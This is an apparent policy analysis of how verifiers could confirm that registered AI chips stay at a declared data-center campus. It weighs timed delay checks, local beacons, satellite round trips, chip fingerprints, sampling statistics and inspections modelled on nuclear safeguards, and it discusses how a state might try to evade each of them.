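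A check with three stations is also vulnerable to copies of the beacon. If the host state extracted the key, it could put one copy near each outer station and have each wait the right amount of time before answering. The response times would then match those of a beacon on the campus, wherever the real one was. The host state needs to know where the stations are to choose the delays, so an inspector could exploit this by timing the beacon with a portable station from an unannounced spot outside the fence.

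Satellite navigation would give the beacon's position without any ground equipment around it. Europe's Galileo system cryptographically authenticates its navigation data, so a receiver can check that the data come from Galileo. IAPS's memo proposes such signals as a supplement for data centers near restricted countries, if chip owners agree to install antennas. Putting the antenna on the beacon would avoid redesigning the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that location checks by GPS or cell tower, which require an antenna on each chip, are two to four years away.

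Authentication shows who produced the navigation data, but not that the signal came directly from the sky. The host state could leave the antenna on the campus roof and run 15 kilometers of fiber from it to the beacon in the hidden building. Every satellite's signal would then arrive 75 microseconds late. A receiver works out its position from the differences between arrival times, which an equal delay does not change. It would therefore calculate the position of the campus and treat its own clock as 75 microseconds fast. IAPS likewise warns that even encrypted military signals might be vulnerable to replay.

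The verifier can make this harder by sealing the antenna inside the beacon. The host state would then have to put the beacon in a shielded room and rebroadcast the signals from the campus to it. A receiver with several antennas could detect that all the signals were coming from one direction rather than from different parts of the sky. IAPS says resistant receivers usually need such extra parts, which are unlikely to fit on an AI chip. A beacon has enough room for them.

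A round trip to a satellite would be stronger evidence than a one-way signal. A satellite at a known position sends a challenge, the beacon answers immediately, and the satellite times the reply. IAPS briefly mentions measuring round trips between satellites and dedicated dishes at data centers, though it knows of no system that does this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also considers delay checks over satellite networks and notes that someone would have to pay for access.

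If the satellite is 30 degrees above the horizon and the host state moves the beacon 15 kilometers directly away from it, the distance grows by about 13 kilometers, which adds 87 microseconds to the round trip. Leaving the dish on the campus and connecting it to the moved beacon with 15 kilometers of fiber would add 150 microseconds instead. One satellite passing on one side cannot detect every move, so the verifier would need measurements from several directions. But if the verifier owns or trusts the satellites, the host state cannot physically access the clock that times the round trip.

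All of these designs still need periodic visits, if only to check the seal and the casing. Visits cannot replace the other protections, because moving a box 15 kilometers takes less than half an hour, and a host state with a day's notice could return an unsealed beacon before the inspector arrived. Inspectors learn more from a visit if the seal records every disturbance since the previous visit.

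### Servers, tags, radio cells and power lines

A beacon can be an ordinary server with a direct cable, a radio tag reader, a mobile base station or a device on the power line. The table assumes that the beacon works as intended and has not moved.

| Design | Distance from the chip | What the verifier needs | What a passed check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in the hall | Up to about 100 m of cable | Entry to the hall, and chips that answer within about a microsecond | The chip is in or beside the hall |
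| Servers around the site | Hundreds of meters to a few kilometers | Space at the fence and cables to the halls | The chip is on or near the campus |
| Short-range radio tags | About 1 cm to 100 m | Readers in the hall and a tag fixed to each chip | The tag is near the reader |
| Private 5G cell | 300 m in simulation | An honest network operator and new chips with a built-in radio | The chip is less than about 300 km of fiber from the cell |
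| Power line | Hundreds of kilometers, by calculation | Access to the power network and new chips | The chip is not thousands of kilometers away |

A radio tag has the shortest range, but it shows only its own location. If someone can peel the tag off a chip and leave the tag in the rack, even an accurate reading doesn't show where the chip is. Tags would therefore need their own seals, and inspectors would have to check some tags by hand.

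Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this problem in 5G CATS by building the radio into the same package as the GPU. They assume that the adversary may control the host's software, the network, the power supply and the space around the chip, but not the private 5G cell at each approved site. A licensed carrier or an independent operator runs the cell, never the chip's owner, and the verifier treats its location as known. This is reasonable if the adversary is a smuggler, but less so under an agreement, where the adversary may be the host state. The host state licenses the carriers, and the cells are the part of the system it would most like to control.

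The chip's encrypted reply identifies the cell the chip is using. The verifier compares this with the carrier's record of where the chip is connected and with the base station's measurement of the chip's radio distance. A cheat who set up an imitation of the approved cell in another country could not create a matching record at an honest carrier. The cheat would have to forward the traffic through the real cell, and the verifier might detect the extra delay. Rajaraman and colleagues specified these cross-checks but did not simulate them. If the carrier follows the host state's orders, it can supply whatever record the verifier expects.

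The carrier also decides how precise the timing is. 5G divides transmission time into slots, and a reply has to wait for a suitable one. In the simulation, a cheat could hide an estimated 973 kilometers of fiber with 1-millisecond slots and 260 kilometers with quarter-millisecond slots. With still shorter slots, the estimate fell to 165 kilometers, although the chip in that test was 100 meters from the base station instead of 300. An ordinary 5G service, with longer slots and fewer chances to reply, almost never rejected a cheat who used up to 1,000 kilometers of fiber, because the wait for the next slot absorbed much of the added delay.

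Repeated checks did better than single ones. Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip if it misses the time limit at least 9 times in 1,000 rounds, whereas an honest chip should miss it about once. On their simulated results, this rule flagged none of 20 honest chips, 14 of 20 chips behind 50 kilometers of fiber and all 20 behind 100 kilometers. The miss rate at 50 kilometers was barely above the threshold. It should be lower at 15 kilometers, so the rule would probably fail to flag most chips in the hidden building. They fitted the time limits to the same results on which they tested the rule, and simulated only one device per cell, so results could differ in a busy data center.

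PowerCATS, an earlier design from 2026 that shares two authors with 5G CATS, sends the timed messages over the power line, which is attractive because every accelerator needs electricity. But Rajaraman and colleagues say power lines are poorly suited to precise timing because of electrical noise, signal loss and changes whenever equipment switches on or off. The PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no queues and a constant error rate, whereas those for 5G CATS come from simulated exchanges.

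The two papers mainly measure how far the verifier can be from the chip and still catch a cheat much farther away. In the basic comparison, the cheat is 3,000 kilometers away and its replies travel at the speed of light with no other delay. The verifier could be up to 1,410 kilometers from the chip with 5G CATS, and between 291 and 619 kilometers with PowerCATS, depending on the configuration. PowerCATS's published one-way delay is 5.3 to 7.1 milliseconds at zero distance. Each kilometer of power line adds 7.6 to 10 microseconds, so a 15-kilometer move would add at most 0.15 milliseconds one way. Both designs could help keep chips out of a distant country, but neither has been shown to keep them on a campus. In most states, the power network is even more firmly under government control than the telephone network.

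### Chips that time one another

The verifier could rely less on foreign equipment by using the chips themselves as beacons. In a *co-location proof*, chips time each other's replies to show that they are close together. An inspector visits the campus, identifies a few of the chips by serial number and confirms where they are, which establishes the location of the whole group.

No such scheme for AI accelerators appears to have been published, but *Proofs of Data Residency* examines a related timed check for cloud storage, in which the verifier's software runs in a protected enclave on the cloud provider's server. It recommends that the side under test compute as little as possible, and preferably only fetch and send data. The same rule would apply to accelerators.

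Suppose each chip accepts another as a neighbor if the reply arrives within 2 microseconds, which limits the distance between them to 300 meters. If the host state moves 5,000 of the 100,000 chips to the hidden building, the moved chips are still neighbors of one another but not of the 95,000 left behind. The verifier sees two separate groups and can tell which one is on the campus because it includes the inspected chips. The verifier can then ask to see the chips in the other group.

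The verifier should not accept long chains of neighbors. If a chain starts at an inspected chip and each chip is within 300 meters of the one before, 50 links could reach the hidden building 15 kilometers away. Requiring each chip to exchange messages directly with several inspected chips would be safer. On a large campus, the verifier would then have to choose inspected chips in every hall, or allow a few links and accept a larger possible distance.

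Co-location proofs work best against partial removal. To remove one rack, a host state has to separate it from chips whose location the inspector has confirmed. It could take some of those chips along, but they would no longer be near the ones left behind. To keep all the timings correct, it would have to move the whole facility to another building with enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips, which is much harder than hiding 5,000.

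Moving the whole facility poses the same problem as moving a beacon, and the remedies are similar. Inspectors could seal some of the confirmed chips to their racks and the racks to the floor, or connect the group to a beacon with a satellite link. The proofs also depend on the chips' security. If the host state extracts the key of an inspected chip, it can put that key in another chip in the hidden building, which will then falsely confirm the location of every chip around it. If the host state can change the firmware that records the times, it does not need to copy the key.

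### What local coverage would cost

The hardware for local beacons is cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024, in calculations it calls extremely tentative, that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data center fees and maintenance. If an agreement covered 50 declared facilities with four servers each, the 200 servers would cost $300,000 to $600,000 to install and $400,000 to $1.3 million a year to run. At $25,000 per server, a much higher figure that Transformer attributes to IAPS, the annual cost would be $5 million.

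These estimates cover only ordinary servers and exclude tamper-detecting casings, satellite antennas, outer radio stations, guards and inspectors. Inspection visits alone could cost more than the servers. Four visits a year to each of the 50 facilities, at an assumed $10,000 per visit, would cost $2 million a year.

Most of these costs depend on the number of sites rather than the number of chips, so consolidation makes local coverage cheaper. If a host state keeps 100,000 chips at 20 sites of 5,000 each, four servers per site come to 80 servers, which cost $160,000 to $520,000 a year to run by IAPS's estimate. If it moves all the chips to one campus, four servers cost $8,000 to $26,000 a year, or at most 26 cents per chip. Quarterly visits at the assumed price fall from $800,000 to $40,000.

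A large campus may need more than four beacons, especially if every hall requires its own set. Ten halls with four beacons each would use 40, half as many as the scattered sites would need. But the halls could share a satellite link, a set of outer radio stations and a visiting inspector. The verifier could also afford to station someone there permanently. The drawback is that each beacon would cover more chips, so a host state that captured or copied one would gain more.

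## Whether every registered chip answers, and keeps answering

Suppose the beacon on the campus is honest and still in its place, and a valid reply reaches it within a few microseconds. The verifier then knows that something holding one chip's key was on or beside the campus at that moment. An agreement needs a much larger conclusion, which is that all the chips registered at the campus are there and stay there. To reach it, the verifier has to assume that

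- the key exists only in the registered chip,
- the chip itself gave the timed reply,
- the chip did not leave between one reply and the next,
- any chip that fails to reply has an innocent reason.

A more precise clock makes none of these assumptions safer.

### Keys that a state might extract

If the host state copied a chip's secret key into a device on the campus, the distance bound would be correct but would apply to the wrong machine. Opinions differ on how hard this would be. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as "unextractable", though GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the answer. Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key. They consider existing chips "likely insecure" because they do not appear to have been tested extremely rigorously, and because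 the attacker would be one of the most capable states and would have physical possession of the chips. Tee and Happel cite an NVIDIA white paper to show that the company did not design its chip security system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Both arguments rest on a lack of proven security, and a smuggler without a specialized laboratory might still fail where a state would succeed.

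Each chip has its own key, so the cost of extracting the keys depends on the kind of weakness the state exploits. If it has to extract each key in a laboratory, hiding 5,000 chips takes 5,000 extractions. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. One billion dollars would pay for $200,000 of work on each chip, more than six times the 2025 price of an H100. If the weakness is in firmware that all the chips run, a single discovery could expose every key.

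A second device could also get a valid identity without anyone extracting a key. The manufacturer issues the certificates that authenticate the keys, so it might certify another device under the same name, either on its own initiative or on a government's orders. China would have reason to worry about this when checking NVIDIA chips in the United States. Scher and Thiergart therefore want both sides to be confident that the chips have no backdoors, and they estimate that new chips with better security would take at least two years.

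They think it would be faster to enclose an existing accelerator and a small separate security processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor would hold the key, and an attempt to open the case could destroy the accelerator. Development might take one to two years, and production and installation another year. Installers would need physical access to every chip.

### What the main processor passes on

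Even if the key never leaves the accelerator, the timed reply may come from the server's main processor, which handles the check on the accelerator's behalf. IAPS's implementation memo says that processor must not be able to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely.

Relaying messages does little harm if the accelerator signs a fresh challenge while the landmark is timing the exchange and the response-time slack is small, because the measured round trip then includes the trip to the chip. Relaying becomes a problem when the verifier establishes identity and distance in separate steps. In the memo's sequence, the chip identifies itself while opening a secure connection, and the landmarks then time a series of pings, typically 20. If the accelerator signs only the opening messages, the main processor can answer the pings by itself, and their timing shows only where the main processor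 is.

A distance-bounding protocol avoids this only if the GPU keeps its secret bits private, which depends on its firmware. A host state that could replace the firmware could make the GPU share those bits with a device on the campus, without extracting the signing key. The verifier therefore has to trust the chip's firmware as well as its key storage.

### Recognizing a chip by its hardware

Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a fingerprint based on the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter, records which number each unit gets, and repeats the race over many rounds. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip, so the full list of numbers can identify the chip.

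For each check, the verifier sends the chip a *seed*, a number that determines which threads take part in each round and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program on it with many seeds and stores the resulting fingerprints. For each later check, the verifier picks an unused seed and compares the chip's fingerprint with the stored one. If the seed never changed, the host state could record the fingerprint once and replay it.

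Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks, and averaged the results over the possible splits. The nearest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8 percent of single checks. When they used two runs per check and kept the better match, this rose to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

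The perfect score therefore comes from paired runs on 24 chips. An error rate of 1.5 percent would fit within the confidence interval, and on a campus with 100,000 chips that rate would mean 1,500 wrong results each time the verifier checked them all. Finding the nearest match among 100,000 records is also harder than finding it among 24.

The verifier could simplify the task by comparing each answer only with the record of the chip that the registry names. It would then need a cutoff for how close a match must be. Tee and Happel did not report how often a different GPU would pass that cutoff, and they found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. They also want tests of whether fingerprints stay stable when chips change temperature, lose power or are moved. They leave open whether an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough to defeat the method.

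Registration would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours. Using one new seed a day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and each seed needs eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. A factory could perhaps fit this into its testing. For chips already in a data center, an inspector would have to make sure that the right chips produced the records.

Producing the fingerprint also takes far too long to allow a precise distance bound. A separate fast exchange could measure the distance, but a fingerprint, unlike a signature, can't authenticate a record of that exchange. So a device on the campus could give the fast replies while the GPU produced its fingerprint elsewhere.

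### The time between two checks

Valid replies at noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday show where the chip was at those two times. Whether it could have worked elsewhere in between depends on how long a move takes. The drive to the hidden building takes less than half an hour, but workers also have to shut down the servers, remove them from their racks, reinstall them and restart them. Suppose the whole move takes four hours each way.

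If only distant landmarks time the chips, the host state doesn't need to bring them back, because they can answer from the hidden building. If a beacon on the campus times them, the host state has to bring them back before each check. The table shows what 5,000 chips could do between checks if the host state knew the schedule.

| Interval between checks | Longest working time elsewhere | Hidden chip-hours per interval |
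|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | none | none |
| 1 day | 16 hours | 80,000 |
| 1 week | 160 hours | 800,000 |
| 90 days | 2,152 hours | about 10.8 million |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty lets a state go up to 90 days without updating its register. Location checks that rare would leave the chips free to be elsewhere 99.6 percent of the time. Daily checks would probably be enough to prevent a state from moving chips away and returning them for each check, because nobody is likely to truck 625 servers back and forth every day.

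Who starts the check also matters. In the export-control procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the Bureau of Industry and Security periodically asks exporters or chip owners to start the pings. If an owner had a day to comply, chips four hours away could be brought back in time to pass. Under an agreement, the landmark should send its challenges without warning, and the deadline for answering should be too short for chips to be brought back.

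Unannounced checks are more powerful when the verifier spreads them out. If every chip gets one challenge a day at a random time, a group of 5,000 chips gets one every 17 seconds on average. If the group spent four hours on a truck, it would miss hundreds of challenges.

Frequent checks can therefore reveal a move that the distance bound can't. If a chip has to answer every minute, the host state can't move it to the hidden building without missing checks, unless it keeps the chip powered and connected on the way. This is true even if the landmark is 60 kilometers away and its delay measurements can't distinguish the campus from the hidden building. The verifier still has to decide what caused the missed checks.

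### Chips that cannot answer

Chips in a working data center often fail to answer for innocent reasons. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5 percent of the time on average. With the same availability, about 500 of the 100,000 chips on the example campus would be out of service at any moment, though some of these might still answer a challenge. Delta is only a rough guide to a large AI site because it mixes older and newer chips.

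Such interruptions can last longer than a move to the hidden building. In one case on Delta, the GPU's system processor, a small processor that takes over control tasks from the main processor, stopped responding and made the GPU unusable. Operators let the remaining jobs on the server finish before restarting it, and the recovery took 23 hours. Cui and colleagues say such maintenance could take up to 48 hours. They also found that the system processor was the most fault-prone part of the GPU hardware. IAPS suggests using the same processor's security functions for location checks, so a common fault could stop a chip from both working and answering the checks.

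Permanent failures are much rarer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year among 1,056 export-controlled GPUs at the center that runs Delta. At that rate, the example campus would replace 450 chips a year. If each faulty chip were away for 30 days, about 37 would be missing at any one time.

A host state could not plausibly explain the loss of 5,000 chips in this way, because the campus would normally take 11 years to replace that many. Smaller losses are harder to judge. The campus replaces 450 chips a year, so it takes about two weeks to replace 16, the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. The host state could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere. A remote check can't confirm that a chip is broken, because a broken chip may be unable to sign anything. The verifier would have to see the chip or its remains before closing its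 registry entry.

Chips in transit or storage don't respond either. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay checks work only once chips are installed and networked, so the checks would miss any diversion between export and deployment. Under the proposal in IAPS's memo, owners would have to report events such as a chip's resale or retirement.

The gap would be widest while a state was consolidating its facilities, because large numbers of chips would be in transit during the 120 days the draft treaty allows for this. The verifier could compare the time of each chip's last reply from the old site with the time of its first reply from the new one. If the journey takes ten hours and the rules allow a week, more than six days could go unexplained.

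An agreement might itself cause chips to stop answering. Scher and Thiergart mention shutting chips down as a simple way to show, in an emergency, that nobody is using them for forbidden training. A chip without power can't report its location, so the verifier would need another way to monitor these chips, which are the ones it most needs to track.

A cheating state would gain less from keeping a chip silent if that also disabled the chip. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down when it can't verify its location. A moved chip would then lose much of its value even if nobody found it. But the lock depends on firmware and a clock inside a chip that the host state controls, and a network fault could stop chips that were never moved. IAPS recommends such enforcement only after thorough testing. A government might also refuse to run its data centers on chips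 that another government could switch off.

### How many chips to check

A remote check takes so few resources that the verifier could challenge all 100,000 chips every day. Sampling becomes useful when a check interrupts the chip's work or when a person has to review each result.

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips is missing and that a missing chip always fails its check. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* random checks find nothing wrong with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the verifier needs

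*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*),

which is about 3/*f* when *f* is small. If 1 percent of the chips are gone, 299 checks are enough. The table gives the number for other losses from a campus of 100,000 chips, assuming that the verifier never picks the same chip twice.

| Missing chips | Share of the campus | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
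| 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 16 | 0.016% | about 17,100 |

Sampling is therefore very good at revealing a large removal and poor at revealing one near the draft treaty's limit.

The verifier has to choose the chips one by one because a host state would probably remove whole servers. Picking 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would save effort and also give about 300 checks, but if 1 percent of the servers are gone, the sample has only a 32 percent chance of including one of them.

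The calculation fails if missing chips can pass the check. In the earlier probability example, a distant landmark gave an incompatible reading 5 percent of the time, whether the chip was on the campus or in the hidden building. Suppose 1 percent of the chips are in the building and the verifier makes 6,000 random checks. About 60 checks reach moved chips, and about three of those fail. About 297 of the 5,940 checks on chips that never left also fail, and the verifier can't tell which failures came from moved chips. If the host state has copied the missing chips' keys, stand-ins using those keys pass every time, so no sample is large enough to reveal that the chips are missing.

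### When honest chips fail

Checking every chip every day produces false alarms. If chips that are still in their declared facilities fail 0.1 percent of their checks, 100,000 daily checks produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If the host state then removes 50 chips and all 50 fail their checks, the verifier gets 150 alarms that day, and two thirds of them are false.

Repeating failed checks filters out passing congestion, but a server waiting for a restart will fail the second check for the same reason as the first. Repetition would solve most of this problem if failures were independent. A chip still on site would then fail twice in a row only once in a million times, so the campus would produce one double failure about every ten days, while the 50 missing chips would fail every time.

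The verifier could also watch the daily total of alarms without investigating each one. If failures were independent, the total would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. A rise to 150, five standard deviations above the mean, would stand out even though the verifier could not tell which 50 alarms were real.

### Errors that a whole site shares

Failures on a campus are unlikely to be independent, because the chips share power lines, network connections, firmware and maintenance crews. On a campus of 100,000 chips, an average failure rate of 0.1 percent could mean that 100 chips fail every day, or that all of them fail together on one day in every thousand.

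Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every 107 days. Cui and colleagues attribute three to networks, two to the file system, two to maintenance and one to power fluctuations during a tornado. None started with a faulty GPU. During an outage at a declared facility, every chip could stop answering at once, and repeating the checks would not help the verifier until the outage ended.

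Even a weak connection between failures has a large effect on the daily total. If the failures of any two chips have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total for *N* chips grows by a factor of

1 + (*N* − 1)ρ.

With 100,000 chips and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 1,000, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 316. Fifty extra alarms would then be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The verifier can recover some of the lost precision by recording the cause of each disturbance and giving the beacons a separate power supply and network route. It should also challenge every chip as soon as an outage ends, because chips removed during the outage may not come back.

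Shared weaknesses distort successful checks in the same way. The figure of 299 checks assumes that every missing chip will fail, but a host state that can copy one chip's key may be able to copy the keys of all chips of that model. If there is a 2 percent chance that it can copy them all, the chance that 299 checks reveal a 1 percent loss falls from 95 to about 93 percent. Checking 30,000 chips would raise it only to 98 percent, and checking all 100,000 would not raise it further, because every check relies on the security of the same chip model.

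### Chips outside the registry

The verifier can challenge only the chips it knows about. If a state owns a million AI chips and registers 950,000 of them, every registered chip could pass every check while the other 50,000 never receive a challenge. Those 50,000 could fill ten clusters of 5,000 chips each.

Building a complete registry would be difficult because it would have to include chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. They hoped that new laws, strong political will and the small number of manufacturers would help governments find a significant fraction of them. They thought new chips would be much easier to track, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

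If a manufacturer issued a certificate for each chip it made, the verifier could find some unregistered chips by comparing the certificates with the registry. The comparison would not show where those chips are or whether their owners have scrapped them, and it would cover only manufacturers that open their records.

A state that makes its own chips may have no reason to open them to location checks. IAPS's memo leaves these chips out of its scheme, which is reasonable for a system meant to track American exports, but they could be the largest gap in an agreement between states. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking critical equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. That tracking would take place at factories and equipment makers, and delay checks could begin only once the chips were registered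 and in service.

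## What delay checks add to inspection, seals and cameras

A delay check works only on chips that are registered, powered and connected. An inspector walking through the machine hall can also count broken, unplugged and unregistered chips. Governments have used inspectors, seals and cameras to track nuclear material for decades, so an agreement on AI chips would probably begin with the same tools. Delay checks are worth adding if they cover something these tools miss.

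### What each method proves

The table compares the methods as they would apply to a declared facility. The last column gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of how well each method works in export control.

| Method | What a passed check shows | How often | Access it requires | How a host state could defeat it | Export control rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site count | Objects with the right serial numbers were in the hall during the visit | A few times a year | Entry to the halls | Dummy servers; moving chips between visits | High |
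| Fixed cameras | Nobody carried equipment through the field of view | Continuously | Entry for installation, then a video feed | Fake video; blind spots | Medium |
| Seals | Nobody has opened the rack or door since the last visit | At each visit | Entry to the halls | Counterfeit seals; repairs as a pretext | Not rated |
| Perimeter controls | No chips left through the guarded exits | Continuously | Staff and equipment at the fence | Chips hidden in other goods; secret exits | Not rated |
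| Video walkthrough | Staff could show the requested racks on live video | On request | A remote view of the halls | Staged rooms; fake video | Medium |
| Random return request | A named chip was within a day or two of the collection point | A few chips at a time | None to the building | Bringing the chip back in time | High |
| Distant delay check | The holder of the chip's key was within the distance bound | Many times a day | None to the building | Copied keys; a hidden site nearby | High |
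| Delay check from a beacon | The holder of the chip's key was on or beside the campus | Many times a day | Entry to install and seal the beacon | Copied keys; a moved beacon | Not rated |

An on-site count is the most direct evidence that chips are in a building, and it needs no new firmware. But false labels can deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in New York of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on them, to deceive inspectors about servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

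Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should compare the credentials of everyone they meet with a list submitted in advance, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and check that the equipment works. For a stronger test, they suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which a replica can't do. An inspector could also unplug a server and confirm that its eight chips, and no others, stop answering the landmark. This would link each key to a machine the inspector can touch. If the host state had copied the keys into other devices on the campus, it would have to silence the right devices at the same moment to pass this test.

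Fixed cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of at least one other and storing a cryptographic key in it, so that the verifier can confirm which camera produced the video. Even genuine video cannot show whether a server on a trolley contains broken or working chips. At the replacement rate assumed earlier, the example campus would swap 450 chips a year, so technicians would often move equipment past the cameras for legitimate reasons.

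Seals work best on equipment that nobody needs to touch. They would suit chips in storage or chips shut down under an agreement, neither of which can respond to a delay check. In a working data hall, a technician would have to break a seal for every repair.

Perimeter controls can keep a building's contents out of view. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union used them at three missile assembly plants. Each side posted 30 monitors to live near a plant and watch its fence and exits without going inside. They examined only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Guards at a data center would have a harder job, because an accelerator fits in a backpack and a van can carry several servers. They would have to search almost everything that left, including the staff's bags.

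In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code chosen on the spot. These requests make it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald also want the video to include signed times and locations, but they acknowledge that this would not rule out forgery. To show the auditor which building is on the screen, the employee could start outside, at a landmark visible in satellite images, and film without interruption until reaching the racks.

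In a random return request, the verifier picks a chip by serial number and the owner must hand it over. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check it and send it back, and the owner could use a spare in the meantime. The deadline is short enough to make smuggling inconvenient, but a chip in the hidden building 15 kilometers from the campus would arrive well before it.

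Collecting the chip at the campus gate would allow a shorter deadline, but slack in that deadline would create the same problem as slack in response times. An honest operator might need an hour to shut down a server and remove the chip, and the drive from the hidden building adds less than half an hour. A cheating operator who worked faster than the verifier expected could make up the difference. The request is more useful for giving the verifier a randomly chosen chip, which specialists can examine for signs that someone has tried to extract its key.

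Avellar and Grunewald rated the methods for export enforcement against state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and brokers who arrange illegal sales. "High" means that a method is difficult for all of them to evade. The ratings are based on the authors' own judgment, not on tests. They also write that an adversary could evade delay checks by using private fiber or taking over a landmark, which seems to conflict with a rating of "High".

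The ranking would change for an agreement, because distant delay checks and return requests, both rated "High", cannot distinguish the campus from the hidden building, while fixed cameras, rated "Medium", provide evidence about the building itself.

### How nuclear safeguards combine the methods

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. They keep accounts of how much each facility contains, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts on site. According to Baker, much of this work is simple, such as counting items, measuring them and tipping containers to test their weight. Inspectors also use radiation detectors and other sensors to find dummy items.

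Once inspectors have counted the material, they can put it in sealed containers, under cameras, or both. If the seals and video show that nobody has touched it, the count is still valid. Avellar and Grunewald describe another nuclear verification tool, the laser curtain, which combines cameras with laser scanners to monitor a virtual boundary around guarded items. A cheat would have to fake the laser readings as well as the video to hide a removal.

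A beacon could do the same job for chips. An inspector would count the chips in a hall, and the beacon's daily checks would show whether the same keys were still responding from there. Unlike a sealed container, the checks would work for equipment in constant use. If a chip were replaced, its key would stop responding and a new one would appear, and the verifier could compare this change with the maintenance records.

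The IAEA bases the time between inspections on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. The interval is usually one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared facility.

The same reasoning gives an inspection interval for chips. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, a limit chosen only for illustration. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 58 days. A host state that moved the chips just after a quarterly inspection could finish the run a month before the next one. Inspectors would have to visit at least every two months, or the verifier would need a check that worked between visits.

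The precedent also includes a serious failure in Iraq, which came close to making nuclear weapons at secret facilities in the early 1990s despite being subject to IAEA inspections. The inspection agreements were designed to verify material at known sites, and Avellar and Grunewald say this focus contributed to the failure.

After Iraq, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit nearly any location in a state. By 2023, more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted one. The IAEA also began to use a broad range of information about each state instead of mainly checking its declarations.

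An agreement that relied on delay checks could fail the same way the early safeguards did. Every registered chip could be in its declared facility and respond on time while the state trained a forbidden model on chips it had never declared. More precise beacons would not reveal those chips, just as weighing Iraq's declared uranium more carefully would not have revealed its secret sites.

Baker reports that the strongest systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. That record covers only a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count violations that escaped detection. Nuclear material is also easier to trace than chips because it emits radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces after the material is gone. If a host state removed the chips from a hidden building before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find racks,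 cooling and a large power connection, which would be suspicious but would fit an ordinary data center.

### Which method should come first

Researchers disagree on whether verification should rely mainly on inspectors or on delay checks. Scher and Thiergart prioritize inspectors because they think physical inspection could start immediately, whereas sufficiently secure on-chip mechanisms are at least two years away. In their plan, states report their data centers, and inspectors check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If a state could move chips and use them between visits, the data centers would also need security cameras and perimeter controls.

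They want governments to develop on-chip location checks at the same time, because these checks need no physical access to the chips and might reveal only a general location. They expect the access that inspections require to be politically difficult. But they argue that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, so an agreement is feasible if the political will is strong enough.

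In Avellar and Grunewald's layered scheme, delay checks come first and run continuously, video provides periodic confirmation, and inspectors visit high-risk sites or places where something looks wrong. They write for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to track chips worldwide on a small budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but they say even this would not fully make up the shortfall. They think these methods could later help monitor international agreements, and that export control is a chance to test them.

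In IAPS's original report, Brass and Aarne are more hopeful about precision but less about security. They think dense landmarks might single out a data center, but they expect capable adversaries to get around the method. They still consider the checks worthwhile because evading them takes money and effort, and a cheat who has to keep up a false location every day may eventually make a mistake.

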